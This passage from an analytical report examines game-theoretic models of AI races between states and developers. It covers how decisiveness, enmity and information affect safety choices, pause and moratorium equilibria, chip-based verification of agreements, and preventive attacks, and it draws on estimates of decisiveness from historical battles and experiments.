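These gaps are small, and at the top end the difference disappears. When m is infinite, both conditions have a risk of 0.49, as in the first table. Public information is clearly worse in that limit only if μ is above 1.44. (The condition that Emery-Xu and colleagues print puts the threshold at 2.84, but the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues already give risks of 0.38 with public and 0.30 with private information at μ = 2.)

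The bigger problem is at the low end. The proof for private capabilities adds each rival's luck to its capability before the rival chooses its safety. It therefore treats a weak but lucky state as if it had chosen the higher safety level of a strong one, although no state knows its luck in advance. The resulting formula isn't an equilibrium of the logistic contest. At m = 4, it gives a safety level of 0.53 for a state of average capability, but that state would do better with 0.65 if its rivals followed the formula.

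Solving the private case at m = 4 without this step gives an expected safety of between 0.75 and 0.8, compared with 0.69 for public capabilities. This makes private capabilities safer than public ones at m = 4, where the paper finds the opposite. The effect of m itself seems more robust, because the risk with private capabilities still rises from under 0.25 at m = 4 to 0.49 in the limit. But the advice to publish capabilities while a race is uncertain needs better support than this model provides.

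Another argument for openness doesn't depend on m. In all these models, the states choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while a safety threshold advances at its own pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is high enough, each firm may hold back as long as the other does.

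Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm hides its progress until it deploys a model, it can build up a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead. Knowing a rival's position can make a state reckless when it has only one decision to make, but can support restraint when it can respond to what the rival does next. The second case is more realistic for AI developers, who make many such decisions, if they can observe each other's progress quickly enough.

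### Enmity is about the stakes

In this model, m measures how predictably research effort turns into success. It is low when researchers have to search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that m stands for the offensive advantage in models of conflict, but that advantage is the attacker's multiplier. Their race involves no attacks, so m does not measure how easily one state can conquer another.

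The 2022 draft applies this to AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power, the state with more resources will probably get there first, and m is high. If they need ideas that nobody has had yet, m is low. Emery and colleagues point out that unpredictable progress, which many people find alarming, could therefore make a race safer by giving developers less reason to cut corners.

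Enmity creates the prize gap G. If two equal rivals both choose safety level s, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − η)s, so the gap is ηs. Unlike the prize in an ordinary contest, this gap shrinks when the rivals become less careful, because a technology that will probably cause a disaster is worth little even to the winner.

Because equal rivals choose s = 2/(mη), doubling their enmity, η, has the same effect as doubling m. Two rivals with η = 0.9 and m = 5 are as careful as two with η = 0.45 and m = 10. An observer who saw only that both rivals were neglecting safety couldn't tell whether η or m was high, just as they couldn't separate m from G using defence budgets alone.

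Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why η might be high. First, the states may already be hostile to each other. The United States took risks in developing the atomic bomb that it presumably would not have taken if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Second, the technology may give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous whoever wins. By contrast, few states would neglect safety to be first with a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter rival. An agreement to share the benefits of advanced AI would lower η in either case, without making the race any less decisive.

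The model also assumes at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real races involve many tests, and the loser's can go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner's safety count for a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. When the loser's safety counts for more, both states become less careful, because a state values its own precautions less when its rival gets the technology.

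This effect can be larger than the effect of m. With unknown capabilities and an infinite m, the formula gives a risk of 0.20 if only the winner's safety matters (μ = 1.44, η = 0.9), and 0.56 if both states' safety matters equally. Halving m to make such a race less decisive would reduce the risk less than stopping the loser's unsafe tests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad a disaster would be for them, on the theory that democracies would mind it more than autocracies would. A state that minds a disaster more is more careful, but it becomes less careful when its rival minds a disaster less.

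### Do the historical cases support the model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with several technology races. Four of the cases concern information:

| Case | What states knew | Gap with the leader | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, 1950s | Private | Large, or thought to be | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
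| South African nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |

During the missile race, Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Four years later the United States had over 1,000. It thought it was losing and worked harder, as the model predicts for a laggard with private information. But the risk in this case is a large arsenal, whereas the risk in the model is an accident caused by poor precautions. The case offers no evidence that either side built its missiles less safely.

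The treaty also fits the model poorly because countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have developed nuclear weapons and chose not to. Every state in the model is in the race and decides only how careful to be, so the model can't explain why a state stays out. South Africa developed its weapons in secret without provoking a race, but it had no close competitor trying to build them first.

The space race fits better. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave priority to its own delayed satellite programme. An attempt in December failed, but it launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. The fit is still imperfect, because Sputnik both revealed how close the two countries were and raised the prestige at stake, which in the model is a rise in η.

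The evidence on decisiveness itself comes from one case, the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues can't measure m directly, so they infer it from the confidence that scientists and officials expressed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought they could predict how long a bomb would take. The Manhattan Project's cost grew to 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. It went ahead with its first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

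The sequence fits the prediction that confidence brings haste, but it doesn't isolate the effect of m. An official could have been certain that a bomb would work and had no idea whether the side with slightly more effort would finish first, especially when German progress was a secret. Enmity also rose just when m is supposed to have risen, because the United States entered the war in December 1941, which made a German bomb far more frightening. The project also did safety work. Before going ahead, its scientists calculated that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, although some went on worrying.

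Experimental evidence from the laboratory gives some support to the model's claim about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also reacted to their opponent's last move, and their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices.

How closely such games match the model depends on who suffers from an accident. In the race models, a disaster hurts everyone. In the two-company game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, unsafe development earns a company more in every round but adds to its risk of losing everything at the end. The other company doesn't share that loss, so a trailing company may be gambling with its own winnings rather than accepting a danger to both.

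### An "all-pay" race without a safety choice

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, study how governments could influence a race to build AI that matches human intelligence across all problems. They call their model an all-pay contest, which makes it sound like the limit in which m is infinite. They mean only that every team pays for its research, whether it wins or not. If team 1 invests x1 and team 2 invests x2, team 1 wins with probability

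p1 = a1·x1 / (b1 + x1 + x2)

This is the ratio form with m fixed at 1 and two added parameters, a1 and b1. a1 is the best chance that team 1's technology could give it, and b1 measures how hard the problem is, so it is possible that nobody succeeds. Because m is fixed, the model can't show what happens when a race becomes more decisive.

A race can have a single entrant without being decisive, as Naudé and Dimitri's model shows. They assume that each team wants the highest possible chance of winning and will invest until it expects only to break even. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of research costs c, team 1 is willing to invest until the two teams' total investment reaches a1/c − b1. The team with the higher limit is willing to keep investing past the point where its rival would lose money, so the rival stays out.

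Suppose a is 0.9 for team 1 and 0.8 for team 2, while b is 0.1 and c is 1 for both. Team 1's limit is 0.8 and team 2's is 0.7, so team 1 invests 0.8, team 2 invests nothing, and team 1 succeeds 80% of the time. Team 1's small advantage drives out team 2, but only because team 1 is willing to give up all its profit.

If team 1 wants profit instead, it invests just 0.09 and team 2 invests 0.61. The weaker team then succeeds 61% of the time and the stronger one 10%. Naudé and Dimitri expect few serious competitors, perhaps half a dozen, and consider this good for safety, but that conclusion depends heavily on the teams' goals.

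Their main policy proposals are a tax on the winning AI, set higher the less "friendly" the AI is, and public procurement, in which a government pays for research and sets conditions. In the example, a 50% tax on the winner cuts team 1's investment from 0.8 to 0.35 but lowers its chance of success only from 80% to 70%, because the last units of research added little. A tax above 89% would end the research.

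Naudé and Dimitri also propose a second prize for partial success. This raises investment because a team now has two ways to profit from its research. They argue that more research means a better and safer AI, but accept that it also makes the powerful AI more likely to arrive. The model doesn't support the claim that more research makes AI safer, since no team in it chooses how safe to be. Similarly, the tax is meant to reward safety, but in the model it only discourages research.

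A prize for the loser would work differently in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where it would lower η and lead both sides to take more precautions without having to do more research. So whether a consolation prize makes a race safer depends on whether developers earn it by investing more or receive it just for losing safely.

### When safety takes time

In some models, carelessness means haste, so a developer becomes safer by waiting instead of by accepting worse performance. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, an advanced AI is more likely to be safe the longer its developer spends on safety research before deployment, though each further month adds less.

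Gan (2026) models such a race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A logistic contest over arrival dates divides the commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all of them hope to gain. With three labs, the most dangerous stage of development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, that stage would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.

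In Gan's model, the labs go fast partly because they want profits sooner and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Those two motives alone would make a lab refuse another month of delay only if the month lowered the cumulative hazard by less than 0.0075. At the speed the labs choose, another month would lower it by 0.083, about eleven times as much, so the wish to beat the other labs has to account for the rest.

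The share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule that the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, over 90% of the difference disappears. Averaged over both possible orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

This is the most concrete support for the idea that a decisive race makes AI developers careless, but it doesn't measure decisiveness. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chooses the contest sensitivity that would make them do so. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the dangerous stage lasted less than about 13 months, no level of sensitivity would produce the assumed behaviour. The calculation shows only how strongly a lead would have to matter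 for the scenario to make sense.

Gan also distinguishes two kinds of openness. In the models above, a state learns from public information how capable its rival is but can't use that information to catch up. If every lab instead published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private, and because rivals abroad can use what the labs publish.

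## When would rival AI powers pause, race or attack first?

In the race models, a state chooses how careful to be but not whether to take part. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) models two states that can pause developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant tasks. According to the paper, pausing can be in a state's own interest if losing control of the AI would do enough harm. This is a reply to critics of a moratorium, who argue that no state would keep to one because a state that paused while its rival went on would lose the contest for supremacy.

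### A race that states can leave

Each state either pauses or races. If a state that pauses wins, its AI is certain to be safe, while a racing state that wins causes a disaster 15% of the time, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. When both make the same choice, the state in front wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/σ))

where L is its lead and σ is what the paper calls technological uncertainty. This is the logistic difference form with m = 1/σ. A lead of 0.2 wins with probability 0.60 at σ = 0.5 (m = 2) and 0.98 at σ = 0.05 (m = 20). A state that races against one that pauses gains an extra 0.15 of performance, equal to the safety it gives up.

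A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs both states C, whoever causes it. If s1 and s2 are the states' chances of avoiding disaster should they win (1 or 0.85), state 1 expects

p1·[s1 − (1 − s1)·C] + p2·[s2·(1 − W) − (1 − s2)·C]

So W is the prize gap between two careful states, and it is separate from σ. Take two equal states with σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 3, so that a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good. A state's payoffs are:

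| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by copying the other. Both pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both racing, although both states prefer the first.

In general, two conditions settle the outcome. Both pausing is an equilibrium if the laggard has no reason to race, which requires

C ≥ (W/0.15)·(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))·P − 1

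Both racing is an equilibrium if the leader has no reason to pause, which requires

C ≤ (0.85·W/0.15)·(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)·(1 − P) − 1

If only the first condition holds, both states pause. If only the second holds, both race. If both hold, the outcome depends on trust, as in the example. If neither holds, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "subversion". For a lead of 0.2 and W = 1, the conditions give:

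| σ | m | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Never | C below 0.03 | C above 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 5 | C below 0.70 | C from 0.70 to 1.57 | C above 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 10 | C below 1.35 | C from 1.35 to 3.56 | C above 3.56 |
| 0.05 | 20 | C below 0.95 | C from 0.95 to 5.22 | C above 5.22 |

A more decisive race makes the laggard harder to restrain. Racing multiplies its odds of winning by 1.35 at m = 2 and by 20 at m = 20, and its own carelessness puts it at risk only if it wins. The leader, however, can pause at m = 20 and still win 73% of the time even if the laggard races, because its lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 the laggard gains by racing.

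The prize gap (W) matters about as much as decisiveness (m). At m = 10, halving W lowers the cost (C) above which both states pause from 3.56 to 1.28, while halving m lowers it to 1.57. But the effect of m is limited, because with W = 1, both pausing is an equilibrium at any m if C is above 5.67. A government that took human extinction seriously would surely put C higher than that. For equal rivals, the obstacle is then mistrust, since both racing also remains an equilibrium up to a C of 8.9 at m = 10 and 53 at m = 20.

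The paper places the unavoidable race close to parity. Under its conditions, the worst case at σ = 0.1 is a lead of about 0.13, where both states race unless C is above 3.1. At parity, a mutual pause is possible once C reaches 1.6. At a lead of 0.13, the laggard can just about make up its deficit by racing, and the leader would lose too much by letting it.

The paper misleadingly describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its formula one of the two states always wins. A large σ makes the winner hard to predict without making superintelligence any less likely. To show that doubt about feasibility encourages restraint, the model would need an outcome in which nobody succeeds, as in Naudé and Dimitri's contest.

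The second label, "pause", means building superintelligence carefully in this model. If both states pause at m = 20, the leader still ends up with safe superintelligence 98% of the time. A moratorium that kept both from building it would deprive the leader of a near-certain win and spare the laggard a near-certain defeat, so the leader might well be the one to refuse, whereas in the model it is the laggard.

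The paper also argues that governments increasingly see C as high. It cites a March 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at the British AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but not of willingness to give up a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

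### How much a head start adds, and what it is worth

A simpler game from RAND, an American research organisation, keeps the two quantities apart in a single line. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that doesn't accelerate when its rival does has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. Accelerating is then the best choice whatever the rival does if

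(0.5 − x)·(A − B) > c

The first factor, the chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating, depends on m. The second is the prize gap. If accelerating raises performance by 0.15, as in the moratorium model, the first factor is 0.07 at m = 2 and 0.45 at m = 20. The first factor can never exceed one half, so mutual caution is an equilibrium if the shared cost is more than half the prize gap, however decisive the race is.

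Accelerating together is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c anyway and might as well accelerate too. No country pauses alone in this game, but a leader may in the moratorium model, where only the winner's carelessness causes a disaster.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Suppose A − B is 1, x is 0.2 and c is 0.1, so accelerating brings a net gain of 0.2 if AGI arrives. If countries fix their strategies at the start, both will stay cautious only if caution has a higher payoff than accelerating alone in the rounds before AGI arrives. That payoff must be 0.02 higher per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 0.2 higher if the chance is 50%. Caution is therefore harder to sustain when governments think AGI is close.

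### Agreements that chips could verify

Both models leave open how a state would know whether its rival is keeping an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for or block uses that an agreement forbids.

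Their model starts with an agreement in force, which is worth 1 to each side. If one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and they race. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the first cheater's chance of winning otherwise, neither side gains by cheating as long as

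U·(1 − d)·q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and d = 0.1 as reasonable values, which makes the agreement stable if q is below 0.74. If rivals detect cheating immediately, the cheater gains almost no lead and q stays near one half. If a secret programme runs for a year before rivals detect it, q could be much higher.

q depends on decisiveness (m), so decisiveness affects how quickly inspectors must detect cheating. In the logistic form, a side wins with probability 0.74 when m times its lead is about 1.05. To reach that probability, the cheater would need a lead of about 0.5 at m = 2, but only about 0.05 at m = 20. If a secret programme gains ground at a steady rate, inspectors have a tenth as long to catch it at m = 20.

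Fast detection can't sustain an agreement if the prize for winning, U, is too large. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and an even chance of winning, cheating is worthwhile once U is above 2.2. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. Their case depends on states caring much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, which is plausible for a satisfied power but less so for an ambitious one.

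They admit that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by an AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on q falls from 0.74 to 0.61, so a milder defeat makes cheating more tempting. The agreement protects both states from losing, and that protection is worth less when losing is bearable. In the moratorium model, a milder defeat makes restraint easier, because one state wins and the other loses even when both pause. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser might therefore calm a race already under way but weaken an agreement not to race.

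A state that is well ahead may not want to sign an agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that an agreement could still suit a leader with an 80% chance of winning, but at their own example values, racing is worth slightly more to that leader (1.08) than the agreement. The leader would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17% or if the laggard offered concessions.

Stricter controls can also make an agreement less stable. If the chips only report violations, a rival that detects cheating can immediately put its own chips to the forbidden use, which keeps q low but could set off a very fast race. If the chips block violations, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the block would pull ahead of rivals whose chips were still blocked.

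### Sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, June 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds breakthroughs that create "wonder weapons", as well as repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation accumulate, giving the two countries a joint interest in nonproliferation.

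The wonder weapons are best understood as a larger prize gap, since they make it worse to be second. Pre-emption adds a first-strike advantage. Like C in the moratorium model, the accumulating danger makes the race less attractive even to the likely winner. None of these changes requires a small lead to be decisive. The result for repeated play is the most surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation, as it can in Abraham and colleagues' game when countries can punish cheating later. But the one-shot game already includes sabotage, and rivals who expect to damage each other in every round have little future cooperation to protect.

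### Would rivals strike first?

Sabotage is a mild form of preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects to be worse off later. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the danger of such attacks makes a race to superintelligence self-defeating. Americans who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and conclude that China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence because it could neutralise their nuclear deterrents. They would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the United States finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

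Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, so the United States wouldn't need to either. It might hide the project, but a project that large uses too much energy, equipment and staff to stay secret. Or its rivals might think they could win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. If spies can steal the research, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, rivals have more reason to use force.

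The argument is mainly about the prize gap G, but decisiveness also affects it. Suppose the laggard would win the race with probability q, and a strike has a chance h of wiping out the leader's lead and restoring even odds. If k is the expected cost of the strike, including the war that might follow, attacking pays when

h·(0.5 − q)·G > k

With a lead of 0.2 and h = 0.5, the laggard would accept losses from attacking of up to 5% of the prize gap at m = 2 and 24% at m = 20. At m = 2 it still has a 40% chance of winning, so it has little reason to start a war. Even at high m, it needs either an effective strike or a very valuable prize to justify an attack.

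Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back than race if it expects the other to hold back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. That threshold is low mainly because mutual restraint is worth so much. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, the required chance would rise to one in two.

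Another of their examples shows how restraint can fail. The United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own AI if it develops superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will develop superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will go ahead.

### A lead that can't be used

The political scientist James Fearon, whose models of war and arming appear above, rejects the assumption of a decisive military advantage. He argues in the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025) that an AGI's owner could conquer a nuclear-armed state only by destroying all of that state's nuclear weapons in one strike or building a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs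 at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success.

The weaker state would also adapt. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, choose its plans by a private coin toss or smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country. Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a lead in resources means against such a state. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure from invasion.

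Fearon says that nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches into auctions. Each side bids by offering to run a risk of nuclear war, so the winner may be the side that cares more rather than the side with the better army. This is different from the all-pay auction of contest theory. When a nuclear state's survival is at stake, m for conventional forces is close to zero. An AI lead could still help a state take territory of minor importance, but Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would mostly help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. In this report's terms, that would lower λ.

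If Fearon is right, rivals have much less reason to attack an AI project. They also have much less reason to race, which is what Katzke and Futerman want to show. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine. Fearon's answer to this kind of argument is that if an AI might be capable of anything, no policy can protect against it, and racing to build one would make no sense either. His case is strong for AI that people can roughly foresee, but weaker for an AI that could control the officers who guard the weapons, which he accepts as an exception.

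### A lead that nobody can see

Timing may be the hardest problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a preventive attack has to come before the lead is decisive. They accept that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals would keep up with gradual progress or see the danger early enough to stop it. But a leap that is too sudden for a rival to match may also be too sudden for it to notice, so the rival would need to foresee the leap and attack before it happened.

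Large data centres are easy to find, but Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signals alone could show whether one is doing civilian or military work. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. A laggard considering a strike would know where the data centres are but would have to guess the value of q.

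Not knowing a rival's progress doesn't necessarily make a state less likely to attack. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when states can't judge each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage objects that speed itself leads developers to neglect safety and security. Much of the benefit Kreps expects comes from openness, and a fast race between enemies is unlikely to be open.

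Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that fears one could still attack to prevent it. He also doubts that the side that is behind would always want to attack. China might let American firms reach AGI first, expecting to copy their work and make better use of it. Destroying American laboratories would then harm China too.

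Rendall and colleagues think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they don't rule out such a war. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, since the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

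Small attacks are more likely than large ones. A state that sabotages a rival's laboratory or corrupts its software may never be identified, which keeps k low, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Mueller notes, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. In the formula, h falls along with k. Quiet sabotage might slow a rival for a while, but a state that expected to lose everything would need a bigger attack, which is easier to trace.

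Some strategists want to base deterrence on the threat of sabotage, with each power ready to disrupt any rival's attempt at AI dominance. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Backup data centres and better security reduce h, so they make an attack less attractive at any m. They also give a rival more to fear from letting the project continue, because it would be less able to stop it later. As Mueller points out, a state can't make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it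 exposed to reassure its rivals.

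## What have wars and laboratory experiments shown about decisiveness?

In the models of AI rivalry, m is an assumption, and the predictions change a good deal when it changes. Experiments can show whether people respond to m as the models predict, but not how large it is in a real conflict, because the researcher sets it. Economists have to estimate that from who won past wars and how strong each side was. The few estimates run from about 0.5 to 3.4. An army twice the size of its enemy wins 59% of the time at the low end of that range and 91% at the high end.

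### The paradox of power in the laboratory

An early experiment tested Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer of two rivals fights harder and gains ground on the richer one. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects, at a low and a high m. They needed both because Hirshleifer expected the richer side to gain only when m is high enough. If one player has 80 units and the other has 20, for example, his model predicts:

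| m | Richer player's fighting effort | Poorer player's fighting effort | Richer player's income | Poorer player's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 42 | 8 |

The poorer player should put everything into fighting at both values of m. The gap between the players starts at 4 to 1, then shrinks to 1.2 to 1 at m = 1 or widens to 5.5 to 1 at m = 4.

The experiments supported the paradox. This counts in the theory's favour, because the prediction is odd and depends on each player anticipating what the other will do. But people playing for small sums may not behave like governments, which are made up of many people. Jia and colleagues describe experiments from 2011 in which Ahn and others had people compete for a prize alone or in groups, with m set to 1. People put in less effort in groups, presumably because they hoped other members would do the work. An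 observer who knew the prize and inferred m from spending would therefore underestimate m for groups. The result also supports Hausken's objection to Hirshleifer's model.

Jia and colleagues list the conditions that make a contest suitable for estimating m. It should have two sides, preferably individuals rather than teams. Both should know the prize and each other's characteristics, and the result shouldn't affect later contests. An experimenter can arrange all of these conditions, but most wars meet almost none of them.

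### Estimates from battles

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m from two sets of military data. One covers 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and gives the number of men on each side. The other has 188 observations from the Second World War, compiled by Dupuy, the military historian whose curves Hirshleifer used. Each battle has one winner and one loser, so Hwang in effect chose at random which army's result to record. He also allowed for some armies being better than others.

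| | Seventeenth century | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of effort | Number of men | Ratio of combat power |
| Estimate of m | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.47 to 0.94 | 2.1 to 4.7 |
| Chance of winning with 50% more | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Chance of winning with twice as much | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Results the formula predicts correctly | 68% | 84% |

*(The chances are for armies of equal quality.)*

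Hirshleifer considered it a basic fact of warfare that being slightly stronger brings a great advantage. Hwang concludes that this advantage appears only in the later data. One of the two estimates of decisiveness is below 1 and the other is above it. In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, leads grow from round to round when decisiveness is above 1.

The two estimates of m aren't directly comparable, though, because they use different measures of strength. Hwang counted men for the seventeenth century, but for the Second World War he had only ratios of combat power, a composite that adjusts troop numbers for factors such as weapons and terrain. A better measure of strength predicts the winner better, which raises the estimate of m even if warfare hasn't changed. And if Dupuy's adjustments drew on knowledge of how the battles went, the ratio would predict the winner better than anything the commanders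 could have known beforehand.

Hwang's results are clearer on the choice between the ratio form and the difference form. He fitted a general formula with an extra parameter, which is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. For seventeenth-century battles, he estimated this parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. When each form is fitted as closely as possible, the observed results are about 300,000 times as likely under the ratio form as under the difference form. This is strong evidence for the ratio form in battles between armies of very different sizes, but it comes from one century. Hwang couldn't repeat the comparison for the Second World War, because the difference form needs actual quantities and not just their ratio. Distinguishing between other formulas is even harder. Jia and colleagues cite a survey that concluded it would take an unrealistic amount of data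 to tell the logistic curve from the very similar normal curve.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973. On average, the attacker had 2.2 times the defender's force. Jia and Skaperdas report that, near this average, raising the ratio by one (for example, from 2.2 to 3.2) increased the attacker's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. In the ratio form, that corresponds to a decisiveness m of roughly 0.5. Better leadership increased the attacker's chance by 45 points and better morale by 27, while better technology had no clear effect.

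The leadership figure may be inflated, because the historians who graded the commanders knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas cite Reiter and Stam's defence that hindsight would have produced very strong correlations between such grades and victory, and that few exist. But a 45-point effect looks like a very strong correlation. If hindsight does inflate the effect of leadership, it may also hide part of the effect of troop numbers, because historians could credit a general for a victory that was partly due to a larger army.

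Rotte and Schmidt's figure also averages over the eras of muskets, machine guns and tanks. They suggest dividing the years since 1600 into seven periods of military technology. As of 2011, Jia and Skaperdas knew of no study that had used statistical tests to find when the relationship between force and victory changed.

These estimates are all for battles. If a war goes to whichever side wins the most battles, as in Kuang and Lu's model, m would be higher for the war than for each battle. With an m of 0.70 per battle, a side with 50% more men would have a 57% chance of winning each battle and a 65% chance of winning a seven-battle war. It would have the same 65% chance in a single contest with an m of about 1.5.

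### Why the estimates may be too low

Troop numbers are a poor measure of force, and this alone can make m look much lower than it is. Suppose m is really 3 and one army has twice as many soldiers as the other. In half of such battles its soldiers are also twice as effective as the enemy's, and in the other half they are only half as effective. It wins 98% of the first group, where its real advantage is four to one, and 50% of the second, where the two sides are equal, so it wins 74% overall. A historian who knows only the troop numbers will conclude that m is 1.5.

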